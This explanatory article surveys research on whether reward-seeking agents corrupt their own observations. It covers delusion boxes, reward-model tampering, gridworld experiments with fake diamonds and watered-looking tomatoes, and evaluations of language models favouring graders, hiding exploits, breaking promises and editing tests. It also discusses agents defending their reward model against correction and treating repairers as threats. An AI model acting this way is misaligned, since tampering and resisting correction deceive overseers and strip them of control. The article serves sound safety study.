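# Can human feedback stop a reward-seeking agent from corrupting its own observations?

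## What is a delusion box, and which agents would use one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. The agent knows the world only through its observations, and in any physical system the reward also depends on an observation, such as a camera image, a sensor reading or a file on a server. A delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, so that it can collect reward without doing its task. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) and argued that most kinds of ideal agent would use such a box. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed a partial remedy in which a person keeps giving feedback about what deserves reward while the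 agent acts.

### Agents, rewards and reward models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that learns to hold a room at 70°F. At each time step, the state is the room's temperature and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks the action, for instance "heater on below 70". It starts out random, and over many episodes the learning algorithm shifts it towards the choices that brought more reward. The objective is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

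Lambert's thermostat reads the state directly. A real thermostat's only observation is its thermometer's reading, which can differ from the state. If the thermostat could also switch on a small lamp beside the sensor, it could get a reading of 70 degrees in a freezing room.

Everitt and Hutter build this gap into their definitions. The state of the world is hidden, and at each step the agent receives an observation and a reward. The true utility is a function of the state, and measures how good that state is by the human's own standards. The agent's own utility function takes only actions, observations and rewards as input, so the two are not guaranteed to agree. A reward-seeking agent chooses actions for the reward they will bring, whatever the designers meant the reward to measure. A reward-seeking thermostat that can switch on the lamp therefore has no reason to prefer the heater. Switching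 on the lamp is observation corruption, a change in the relation between the world and the observation that misinforms whatever computes the reward.

Whether an agent ever finds the lamp depends partly on how it learns. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes model-free algorithms, which look for a good policy by trial and error alone, from model-based algorithms, which also learn a model of the environment and use it. Everitt and Hutter's example of a model-free algorithm is DQN, which learned to play Atari games by estimating how much reward each available action would bring. A model-free thermostat would have to stumble on the lamp trick before it could learn to repeat it, while a model-based one could learn that lamps give off heat and that the sensor responds to heat, then plan the trick without ever having tried it. Everitt and Hutter point out that the distinction is somewhat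 blurred in theory, because a model-free agent may build an implicit model of the world while estimating rewards. They keep it because some of their remedies need an explicit model.

A designer can write the reward for a thermostat as a formula, but nobody can do this for most tasks that people care about. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the formula with a reward model (Everitt and Hutter call it the reward predictor), a learned function that turns observations and actions into the reward the agent maximises. Their method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward. In the second, a person watches pairs of video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks the better clip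 in each pair. The third fits the reward model to these choices, which are the feedback data.

The fitting works backwards from the choices. Add up the rewards that the model predicts over each clip, and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The model's probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With totals of 2 and 1, this probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to match these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters still make mistakes even when the difference between two clips is obvious. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment was enough to teach it Atari games and simulated locomotion.

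The same technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became famous with ChatGPT. Its reward model takes a prompt and a completed answer and returns one score for the whole answer. In the basic recipe that Lambert describes, developers collect the comparisons and train the reward model before they optimise the language model against it. Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned, so their experiments had a human in the loop.

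### The box

Ring and Orseau's paper is older than all of this. Its agents have little in common with a neural network and are variations on AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that Hutter had defined some years before. AIXI begins with a probability for every computable environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that simpler environments start out exponentially more likely than complex ones. Each new observation rules out the environments that would have produced something else, and the agent plans using the mixture of those that remain. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

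Write h for a history, the full record of actions and observations so far, and ρ for the agent's beliefs. A utility function u gives each history a number, and a horizon function w fixes how much each future step counts. The agent values histories and actions by two rules:

- v(h) = w · u(h) + the highest v(ha) over all actions a
- v(ha) = the sum over all observations o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Under the first rule, the value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best action from there. Under the second, the value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probability. The agent takes the action with the highest value. The utility function u depends only on the history, which contains only actions and observations, so two worlds that produce the same history are worth the same to the agent, however much their true utilities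 differ.

Ring and Orseau then split the environment in two. The inner environment is the actual world, which emits an observation at each step. The delusion box applies a function d to each observation before the agent receives it. The agent supplies d, since each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box to run and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The thermostat, for example, might combine "replace every reading with 70" and "heater off" in a single action. At the start, d is the identity function, which leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment cannot read the program, a simplification meant to stress how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. The agent does not know at the outset that its actions have two parts and has to discover the box by exploring. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident that the box exists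 as their argument requires.

They meant the box as an abstraction for any such shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that an experimenter could easily attach one to any reinforcement-learning environment. The paper suggests it would be more valuable to study worlds where the box arises naturally, like a physics simulation detailed enough for an agent to alter the light waves around it.

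### Four agents

The four agents that Ring and Orseau compare share the two rules above and differ only in utility and horizon.

| Agent | Utility at a step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, a number from 0 to 1 contained in the observation | The next m steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet a fixed goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
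| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its observation correctly; otherwise 0 | The next m steps, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), so that improbable histories score higher | Only the step m steps ahead |

The reinforcement-learning agent is the simplest case. Its reward is part of its observation, so it programs the box to set that part to 1, the maximum, and leave the rest unchanged. Only doubt that the box exists could stop the agent from using it, and Ring and Orseau work out how much doubt that would take.

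Let P be the agent's probability that there is a box, and r the average reward per step that it expects if it does not use one. Suppose it tries to use the box. If the box exists the agent gets 1 at every step, and if not it gets at worst 0, so the attempt is worth at least P. Now suppose it leaves the box alone. In a world with a box it earns r. In a world without one, grant it the most it could possibly earn, which is 1. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most

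P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent is certain to prefer the box once the lower bound on using it exceeds the upper bound on abstaining:

P > 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time P passes 1/1.5 (about 0.67). For one that averages 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1 (about 0.91). A higher average from honest work therefore delays use of the box only a little. The threshold is below 1 for any r below 1, and exploration can bring P as close to 1 as one likes, as Hibbard (2011) notes when restating the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*.

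The agent could switch earlier than either bound, because both favour honest work by assuming that a world without a box would give the full reward of 1. If the agent instead expected the same average reward r there as anywhere else, abstaining would be worth only r, and the agent would switch as soon as P exceeded r, which is 0.5 in the first example and 0.9 in the second.

The threshold can be far lower for the goal-seeking agent, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the agent can satisfy the goal with three faked observations, while reaching it honestly takes ten steps. The box is then worth at least P · 2⁻³ and honest work at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. If faking saves only one step, the threshold is 50%.

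The prediction-seeking agent gets its utility from predicting its observations correctly, and the delusion box can let it do so forever. Each time an ideal predictor is wrong, it eliminates at least half of the environments, by weight, that it still considered possible. If the prior probability of the true environment is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the predictor may need around a thousand errors to identify it. It needs fewer to learn that the environment is one of the many that contain a box. Once the agent puts more than half of its belief on such environments, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and no longer needs to understand the environment behind it.

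These agents delude themselves in different ways. The reinforcement-learning agent falsifies only its reward and still perceives the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and perceive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer perceive the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, since it may try the box but will not use it constantly. It scores by reaching histories that it had thought improbable, which amounts to ruling out as many environments as it can. The agent's own program determines what the box shows, so the agent learns only that a box exists. That rules out environments without boxes, but the agent learns nothing more by using the box again. Observations from the inner environment can keep ruling out candidates until little more than the true one is left. In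 an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that an agent can fake rewards but cannot introduce new knowledge into its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it would introduce.

In the same interview he conceded that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. Faced with randomness, it may mistake noise for information and, in his example, watch a detuned television forever, which one could fairly call self-delusion. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this family, places knowledge-seeking agents in a grid next to a tile that emits random symbols. Two that seek improbable observations stop exploring and watch the tile. A third, which values only changes in its own beliefs, ignores the tile and explores normally. This third design comes from *Universal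 Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), which showed that it does not count noise as information. The same flaw could draw the 2011 agent to a delusion box that contains a random number generator. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) says that this agent prefers the real world only if the box cannot generate random output.

The repaired agent avoids the box because it pursues no reward at all, but this also limits its use for tasks such as heating a room. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be best suited to general intelligence, which leaves open how to make it do a particular job. To keep agents with ordinary tasks from using the box, Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of over its observations. An agent that maximises the output of a reward model would use the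 box, just as the reinforcement-learning agent would.

### Survival, and what the model leaves out

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which gives the agent something to lose. In one special case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. With the box set to 1, the reinforcement-learning agent can lose reward only by losing its code, so the optimal agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to keep its code intact. It has faked only its reward, so it can still watch for danger. The goal-seeking agent must blind itself to use the box, so Ring and Orseau imagine that it would first seek a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. A deluded agent therefore need not be passive, and by this reasoning it would count a person who comes to repair it as a threat.

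Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than as theorems with proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments, though they look formal, are not complete proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. The arithmetic for the reinforcement-learning agent is sound if its premises hold. The strongest premise is that exploration has already made P high enough. All four agents are also uncomputable. Ring and Orseau chose them because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. Their conclusion is therefore about what a planner without limits would do to maximise reward. A trained network might never find the box, or might find it but be unable to program it.

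The 2011 model also omits the human. Nobody notices that the reward has stopped tracking the world, and nobody could do anything about it, because the reward reaches the agent through the channel that the box controls. The lower bound on the value of using the box depends on this lack of intervention. A single program d keeps earning the maximum reward at each of the next m steps because nothing in the environment ever changes which observations are rewarding.

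## Why does a learned reward model give the agent a reason to corrupt its observations?

At any single step, a learned reward model is a fixed function whose only information about the world is the observation. An agent can therefore get more reward at that step either by improving the world or by supplying the observation that an improved world would have produced. Everitt and Hutter traced each way an agent could raise its reward without doing its task. Changing the agent's objective prevents some of these, but the agent can still raise its reward by corrupting its observations.

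### From action to reward

At each step, the agent's action changes the state of the world, the state produces an observation, the reward model turns the observation into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward signal. The designers want the agent to raise the reward only by improving the state. But sensors, reward models and reward signals are physical objects or files on a computer, so the agent's actions may be able to change them directly.

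The reward signal is at the end of the chain. Everitt and Hutter imagine a reinforcement learning agent that administers a computer network. While inspecting a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its reward. It sets the variable far above its normal range, then encrypts the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the value again.

The agent can also tamper with the reward model, which produces the reward signal. In another of their examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Changing the signal affects the reward at one step, whereas a new reward function determines the reward at every later step.

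Earlier still is the observation. A surveillance agent earns reward when there is less crime, so it short-circuits its cameras, and no crime appears on the black screens. Here the reward model and the reward signal both work exactly as their designers intended. (An agent might also interfere with the feedback data or with the person who supplies it, which calls for different defences.)

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drew this chain as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose nodes include the agent's decisions and rewards. In simplified form, two equations describe the later links:

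- Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)
- Rₜ = R(Oₜ; Θᴿₜ)

Sₜ is the state at step t, Oₜ the observation and Rₜ the reward. Θᴿₜ stands for the current settings of the reward model. Θᴼₜ stands for whatever fixes the relation between the world and the observation, such as the direction of a camera or a piece of tape on its lens. An action A₁ can then reach the next reward by three paths:

- A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, the intended path through the world
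- A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂, through the reward model
- A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, through the relation between world and observation

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* applies the same kind of diagram to the reward function, with the intended path in green and the path through the reward function in red.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its reward. It can have such a goal only for nodes that lie on a directed path from one of its decisions to a reward. Such a path shows only that the goal is possible, because an arrow allows for a dependence between two nodes but doesn't guarantee one. They therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its observations.

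### Judging plans by the present reward model

An agent that plans ahead has to put a value on futures that it only imagines. The standard objective adds up the reward signals that it expects to receive:

γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₖ is the reward signal at step k, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Current-reward optimisation replaces each signal with the score that the present reward model gives to the imagined history:

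γRₜ(h₁) + γ²Rₜ(h₂) + γ³Rₜ(h₃) + …

Here hₖ is the record of actions and observations up to step k, and Rₜ is the reward model at the current step t. An action taken now can change Rₜ₊₁ and every later version, but the sum uses only Rₜ, which the action cannot change because it is already in place when the agent chooses. The reward signals no longer appear in the sum either. Everitt and Hutter called this method simulation optimisation, and suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use it, in a 2007 design for agents that can rewrite their own code.

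The thermostat shows the difference. Suppose that the room is at 50°F, that the heater needs three steps to bring it within two degrees of 70, and that the agent plans ten steps ahead without discounting. Four plans are open to it:

| Plan | Thermometer reading | Total reward signal | Total by the present reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | Near 70 from the fourth step | 7 | 7 |
| Write 1 into the reward signal at every step | 50 throughout | 10 | 0 |
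| Install a reward model that always returns 1 | 50 throughout | 10 | 0 |
| Switch on the lamp beside the sensor | 70 throughout | 10 | 10 |

An agent that maximises the reward signal is indifferent between the three ways of cheating and prefers any of them to using the heater. A current-reward optimiser gains nothing by overwriting the signal or the reward model, because it scores those plans by the readings they would produce, which are 50, but it still chooses the lamp.

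The method needs an agent that can ask for the reward of an imagined situation without visiting it. Everitt and colleagues consider this feasible in many applications, because the reward function is usually a computer program that the agent can run on any input. The agent must also separate its prediction of what will happen from its evaluation of it. Model-based agents can do this, but a model-free agent learns the two together, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to build a model-free version.

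Current-reward optimisation also leaves open whether the agent will defend its reward model against change. If the agent foresees that a different reward model would lead it to act differently later, it usually has a reason to prevent the change, because those actions would score worse under its present model. This applies even when the change is a correction from the human in the loop. An agent that plans as if its present reward model will determine all its future actions has no such reason. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent that lets its designers correct it in this way will not protect its reward model from hackers either.

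### Why the observation is different

The sum still depends on the observations, because each imagined history hₖ includes them. One could try the same approach one step earlier and judge imagined states by what the sensors in their present condition would show. The lamp plan would then score 0, because a thermometer with no lamp beside it would read 50 in that room.

Everitt and colleagues considered this idea and explained why it is harder to carry out. A reward model takes a string of bits as input, and the agent can give it any string. The function that turns the world into an observation takes a state of the world as input, and it is usually very complex and outside the designers' control, so they can't give the agent a program for it. The agent may learn an approximation of this function as part of its model of the world. But to hold the sensor fixed, the designers would have to separate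 the state of the sensor from the state of everything else, and the agent's model may have no clear boundary between them.

Designers could instead leave the sensor alone and train the reward model to recognise faked observations. In principle, a reward function that scores whole histories could give no reward to any plan that corrupts the observations, but a learned one can do this only if it can distinguish such plans from honest work. Everitt and Hutter describe a reward model that has learned from books that happiness is good but cannot distinguish a real smile from a fake one. Its agent persuades its supervisor that they would look more attractive with a smile painted on their face.

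Small changes to what a neural network sees can make it fail. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Kevin Eykholt and co-workers put tape on a Stop sign. To a human driver it still looked like a Stop sign with a little graffiti, but the network confidently classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A factory robot might similarly put up coloured tape until its reward model classifies every box as being in the right place.

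Everitt and Hutter also worry that an agent that improves itself may come to reason better than the reward model that judges it, because the agent is unlikely to improve the reward model too.

### Real and fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the incentive with a gridworld, a board of square tiles on which a simulated agent moves one tile at a time. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The board holds one real diamond. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function receives the same view. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area.

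Two tiles let the agent corrupt this view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to what the agent sees, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. A fake moves with the agent, and the paper compares it to a picture that the agent tapes over part of its camera lens. Four fakes fill the view, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

In the honest plan, the agent moves one step up and one step right, which pushes the diamond into the goal area, and then stops. The reward is 1 at each step from then on, and the goal area actually contains one diamond.

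The agent corrupts its observations by visiting the special tile four times, until all four visible tiles show a diamond. It then walks to a spot where its view falls on the goal area and stops there. If the goal area measures two tiles by two, the view can cover it exactly, and the reward is 4 at each step even though the goal area is empty. The exact size matters little, since two fake diamonds in the goal area already give more reward than the one real diamond.

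The fakes take longer to set up, however. Suppose the agent needs eleven moves to collect four fakes and reach the goal area, but only two for the honest plan. Over an episode of T steps, the honest plan earns about T − 2 and the fakes earn about 4(T − 11). Both earn 12 at T = 14. The honest plan earns more in shorter episodes, but over 20 steps it earns 18 and the fakes earn 36. Once all four fakes are in place, the agent has no reason to deliver the real diamond as well, because every tile that could show it already shows a fake.

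Current-reward optimisation does not change this ranking. The agent predicts a view with four diamonds in the goal area, applies its present reward function and gets 4. The method does help on another version of the board, where a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 and a rock −1, but stepping on a special tile changes the reward function so that a rock is worth +1. An agent that maximises the reward signal steps on the tile, then delivers a diamond and a rock for a reward of 2. A current-reward optimiser scores the same delivery at 1 − 1 = 0, so it prefers to deliver only the diamond.

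### Corrupted, misleading and faulty observations

An observation can misinform a reward model even if nobody has interfered with a sensor. Everitt and Hutter distinguish three cases. The surveillance agent with the blacked-out cameras corrupts its observations, because its action changes how the sensor responds to the world. A cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing dirt may point its camera at a clean part of the room. The picture is accurate, but it misleads a reward model that treats it as a picture of the whole room. A self-driving car may discover an existing bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination.

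What counts as tampering is not always clear. Everitt and colleagues define it as a change in the relation between the world and the observation that goes beyond its intended range of variation. A robot has to turn its head to do its work, so turning away is normally within that range, and the cleaning robot arguably does not tamper. The same paper lists the GPS bug as tampering, although Everitt and Hutter had classified it as an error in the sensor's design.

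The definition also counts only the features of the world that matter for the task. Without this restriction, a robot that held a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera would not be tampering, since the camera would still accurately show whatever was in front of it. With the restriction, the robot is tampering because it has changed how the camera's image relates to the floor.

The three cases need different repairs. Engineers can shield a camera against short circuits and fix a bug in a receiver, but neither would stop the robot from looking away. To prevent that, the reward model has to take account of where the robot has looked, or receive a view that the robot does not control. A reward-seeking agent has the same incentive in all three cases, because the reward model gives a high score to an observation that the agent can bring about without doing the task.

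### Two partial brakes

Corrupting its observations can also make it harder for the agent to see what it is doing. If it shares a camera with the reward model, every fake diamond on the lens hides part of the board from the agent. In the causal diagram, arrows run from each observation to the agent's next action, so the agent has a reason to keep its observations informative as well as a reason to fake them. Suppose that an agent with four fakes on its lens reaches the goal area with probability p, and earns nothing if it fails. Ignoring the time that preparation takes, its expected reward is 4p per step with the fakes and 1 with the real diamond. The blocked view therefore deters the agent only if p is below 1/4.

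The agent can often avoid even this drawback. An earlier version of the gridworld gave it a view of nine tiles, and Everitt and colleagues remarked that it would benefit from scouting and memorising the path to the goal area before covering its camera. It may also be able to fake only the part of the observation that the reward depends on, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent did when it changed its reward and left the rest of its view intact. The agent also needs information only while it has something left to do. Once it stands in front of the goal area with four fakes on its lens, it can collect the maximum reward without seeing anything.

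The deterrent disappears when the reward model has its own sensor, because an agent that can tape over the reward model's camera and keep its own clear loses nothing by doing so. A separate camera may still be worth having if the agent can't reach it, but if the agent can, the separation strengthens its incentive to tamper.

The other safeguard limits which plans the agent considers. Everitt and Hutter ask why a clever agent would not build a second set of sensors and controls, act freely through it, and use it to feed perfect observations to the original sensors. The reward model would still score only what the original sensors report. Their answer is action-observation grounding, which in their model means that the agent searches only over policies that choose one of its original actions based on the history of its original actions and observations. A plan that involves reading a new camera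 or moving a new arm is not such a policy, so the agent never considers it.

Under this restriction, the agent can still corrupt its original observations through its original actions, as in all the examples above. The robot, for instance, tapes over its camera with the arm it already has. The restriction also applies only to the agent's inputs and outputs, not to their effects, so it does not obviously stop the agent from using its original arm to build a separate machine, with its own sensors and controls, that keeps the original camera supplied with pleasing pictures.

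It is also unclear whether a real system would be grounded. The ideal agents in Everitt and Hutter's analysis are grounded by definition, because the mathematics specifies what they search over. A practical program only approximates that search, and Everitt and Hutter call keeping the approximation to the original channels an important open question. As a warning, they cite a 2002 hardware experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, in which an optimisation process found a solution outside the bounds its designers had in mind.

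## Do trained systems act on this incentive?

On the diamond board, fake diamonds earn more reward than real ones, but a trained system will collect them only if training has produced a policy that seeks them. Evidence on this point often mixes up three kinds of behaviour that the thermostat could show. If its designers compute the reward only on the hour, the thermostat can exploit the flawed score by heating the room only for the last ten minutes of each hour, although every reading is accurate. If it switches on the lamp beside the sensor, it corrupts an input to the score. It pursues reward as a goal if its behaviour follows whatever it believes the reward depends on. Such a thermostat would chill the room once it learned that low readings now earned the reward, even if it knew that the occupants wanted warmth.

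A thermostat could do any of these without the others. It might switch on the lamp out of habit, without representing reward, or it might pursue reward but still run the heater because no lamp is available.

### Why a capable planner would test its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 according to how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. After the agent has worked for a while without tampering, two hypotheses fit everything it has observed: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number in the camera's image. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The reward is then 1, so the agent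 has a reason to leave the paper there.

The designers cannot prevent the agent from corrupting its observations by sending a large reward whenever the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and nothing it observes could disprove this.

The test is also cheap. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 per step, that 1,000 steps remain, and that the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability p. If the hypothesis is right, the paper gains 0.5 at every step, or 500 in total. If it is wrong, the agent loses at most 0.5 on one step and puts the paper away. The test is worth making when

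500p > 0.5(1 − p),

which holds for any p above about 0.1%. Ring and Orseau's threshold for an agent with the same average reward was 67%, but they compared using the box at every step with never using it. An agent that can experiment and then stop needs much less confidence.

The argument rests on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does, and it must weigh what it would give up to run an experiment against the value of the answer. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and the experiment must require it to give up little. It must also have some possible plan for taking control of the reward and be able to beat less capable opponents who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that an agent with only a few restricted actions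 may have no such plan, whereas access to the internet could open up many. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The assumption about bias is the easiest to doubt. An agent that strongly favoured explanations about the world over explanations about cameras might start with p far below 0.1% and never run the test. The argument also assumes that the agent works out what its reward depends on and then plans to get more reward. AIXI does this by definition, but a trained neural network may not.

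### What reward does during training

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent aims at. He was writing about model-free policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models. After an action a in a situation s, such a method changes the policy's parameters θ by roughly

Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇log π(a | s).

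Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking the action, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises it. R is the reward, b is the expected reward, and α is a small constant. The reward appears only as a multiplier that sets how strongly the action is reinforced. The policy does not receive R as an input and need not represent it. If a thermostat has earned reward only by heating, these updates make it more likely to heat, and a lamp it has never switched on contributes nothing to them.

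Turner also rejected the inference that an agent must want reward because training selects for it. Training selects equally for anything that accompanied the reward, such as warm rooms if the agent was rewarded in them. Evolution selected organisms for reproductive fitness, yet fitness is not their overriding aim. He added that an agent that had come to care about its task would have a reason not to tamper, because it would foresee that the rewards from tampering would reshape it into an agent that neglected the task.

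Turner's argument does not cover every agent. He accepts that AIXI would maximise reward. So would any planner that ranks imagined futures with a reward model, as a current-reward optimiser does. The writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post on the dispute.

By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating. This undermines another of Turner's premises, that an agent would learn its task well before it had any concept of reward, so early training could not reinforce reasoning about reward. Turner has since withdrawn that part of the argument, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system whose main aim is the reward signal itself.

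Cohen and colleagues describe what an agent would do if it planned for reward, while Turner disputes that training produces such agents. Both could be right, and only experiments can show which kind of agent a given training method produces.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

An agent can learn to corrupt its observations without any concept of reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Everitt, Orseau and others, 2017), a set of test environments, includes a small demonstration. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and must keep returning because they dry out at random. It earns reward for the tomatoes that look watered in its observation. Stepping on a tile with a bucket makes every tomato look watered to the agent without watering any of them. A hidden performance score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

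Two model-free algorithms, Rainbow (an extension of DQN) and A2C (a policy-gradient method), both learned to collect a high reward while scoring poorly on the hidden measure.

The bucket is a one-tile delusion box, and the result shows that standard algorithms will learn to use one. This does not refute Turner, even though A2C belongs to the family he wrote about, because A2C only had to reach the tile by chance, receive more reward there and have that move reinforced. Random wandering soon leads to the bucket. Taping four fake diamonds to a lens takes a longer sequence of moves, which a model-free agent is less likely to complete by accident.

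### Flawed scores in language models

Most reports of cheating by language models concern flawed scores. For example, a coding model may earn reward when its program passes a set of tests, and some programs pass without doing the task. In an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

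Models vary widely in how often they cheat. When the security company Gray Swan tested models across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models had rates above 10% (TechRadar, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

These rates do not establish a motive. A model may have learned one narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, just as the gridworld agents learned to use one tile. Its written reasoning may also be inconclusive. Turner points out that a phrase like "to get higher reward" can be loose wording for doing well, or can repeat what the model has read about AI. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system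 that aims to perform well in training and evaluation.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, for example, the automatic grader that scores code during training favors double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other set reverses this. The documents include memos, news articles and training manuals, with about 4,600 for the grader and as many for the leadership. They describe only these preferences, not how any model behaves. Both copies then write code, and the researchers count which style they use.

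Write R(G_f, D_not-f) for the share of programs with feature f when the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers the opposite. The measure is the difference

R(G_f, D_not-f) − R(G_not-f, D_f).

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The researchers convert the shares to log-odds before averaging over tasks, so that shares near 0 or 100% remain comparable with the rest. They need the opposing party because a model that reads only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing and comply for the users' sake.

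To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified each version's target each time. On three other sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above users even for the version trained to please users. The researchers attributed this to that version's weak training and the original model's existing bias towards the grader.

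They then examined four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

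A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To get the access rights for a task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but the task required that tool. Late in training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the documents had a much smaller effect. The late model had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it was given any documents. Most of the difference therefore came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it expected to score well.

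Training a model to exploit flawed scores can also strengthen a separate tendency to pursue a grader's approval. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues ran their measure on both models and on the unmodified originals, using a preference for one way of building lists in Python. After this training, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned.

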